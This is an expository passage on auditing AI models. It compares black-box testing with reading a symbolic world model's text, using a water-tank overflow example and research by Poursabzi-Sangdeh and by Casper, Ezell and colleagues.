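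In the third experiment, participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and the difference in correcting mistakes disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the visible numbers had distracted people from the odd apartment, and that calculating the model's high price had drawn their own estimates toward it. The fourth experiment removed the calculation and warned some participants that the apartment was unusual. People who saw the inside of the model again did worse if they weren't warned, but there was no significant difference among those who were.

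These participants were using a model to estimate prices and had not been asked to audit it. The experimenters came closer to an audit when they saw from the model's numbers that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, and chose apartments that would expose the mistake. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues list this as a benefit of transparency. An auditor can probably avoid some of the harm by estimating what should happen in the real tank before reading the model's rules, and by having software flag unusual cases.

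### What the text adds to black-box testing

An auditor without the text can still learn a lot by testing. In the original tank model, water spills if the level is between 8 and 9 and the command is "closed". A tester who picked levels and commands at random would hit this combination 5% of the time and would have a 95% chance of finding it within 60 tests, so reading the text would have saved little effort. But for the new version, two lines of reasoning about the text show that spills are impossible, which 60 tests without a spill would not show.

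Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several kinds of access. With black-box access, auditors choose inputs and observe outputs. Grey-box access also gives them limited information about a system's internal workings, and white-box access lets them see all of it, including a neural network's weights. Outside-the-box access covers information about how developers built and use the system, such as training data, documentation and internal test results. Like Agarwal, Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue that a finite number of tests generally can't provide a guarantee.

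Casper and colleagues count source code as outside-the-box information, which makes sense for a neural network because its knowledge is mostly in its weights. In a symbolic world model, the program text is the model, so an auditor who receives it, along with any learned weights, has human-readable white-box access. Casper and colleagues report that Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs, a claim they call unsubstantiated. The claim holds for single predictions about the tank, where running the program is more reliable than reading it, but not for determining whether a spill can ever occur.

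Beyond using the text in proofs, an auditor can search it for every rule that mentions the valve and compare two versions line by line. A black-box tester can only compare the versions' outputs, and may miss a difference that appears for few inputs. The text also helps the auditor choose tests. An auditor who sees a threshold at 8 knows to test just below, at and just above 8, and one who sees a constant outflow knows to take measurements at several depths.

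An auditor can easily rerun a program, stop it partway through and look at `sensor` or `valve` to help locate a fault. A black box can also give the same answer every time, but it doesn't show these intermediate values. If a complete agent spills water, its outputs alone don't show whether the model, the goal or the search caused the spill. An auditor who can examine the parts separately can test the model by running it on the agent's last command and comparing its prediction with what happened.

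Repairs can then be small. To allow for the slow valve, the designers could lower the overflow threshold from 8 to 6. With the valve closed, a level below 6 would rise to less than 8, and then to less than 10 in the extra minute before the valve opened, so a tank that started below 8 would not spill. By contrast, according to Casper and colleagues, the main repair available after black-box testing is to train a system on the cases it got wrong, which can leave the underlying problem in place. Some readable models are also harder to repair than others. In PoE-World, deleting one expert can change the balance among all the others that help predict the same quantity. Each program also describes only one environment, as *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* notes, so the auditor has to start again with the next.

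*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit needs at least black-box access. Black-box tests run the system itself, so their results reflect how it behaves in practice. They can also reveal less about a developer's secrets, and they work for any kind of model. This is a strong reason to test the complete agent even when its world model is readable, because the text doesn't include the goal, the search or the real valve. But the results are only as informative as the tests the auditor chooses. If the operators always start the tank at 3 units and open the valve at 5, they will see no spill. An auditor who has read the overflow rule would start the firefighting agent at 7 units, and the real tank would spill in the second minute.
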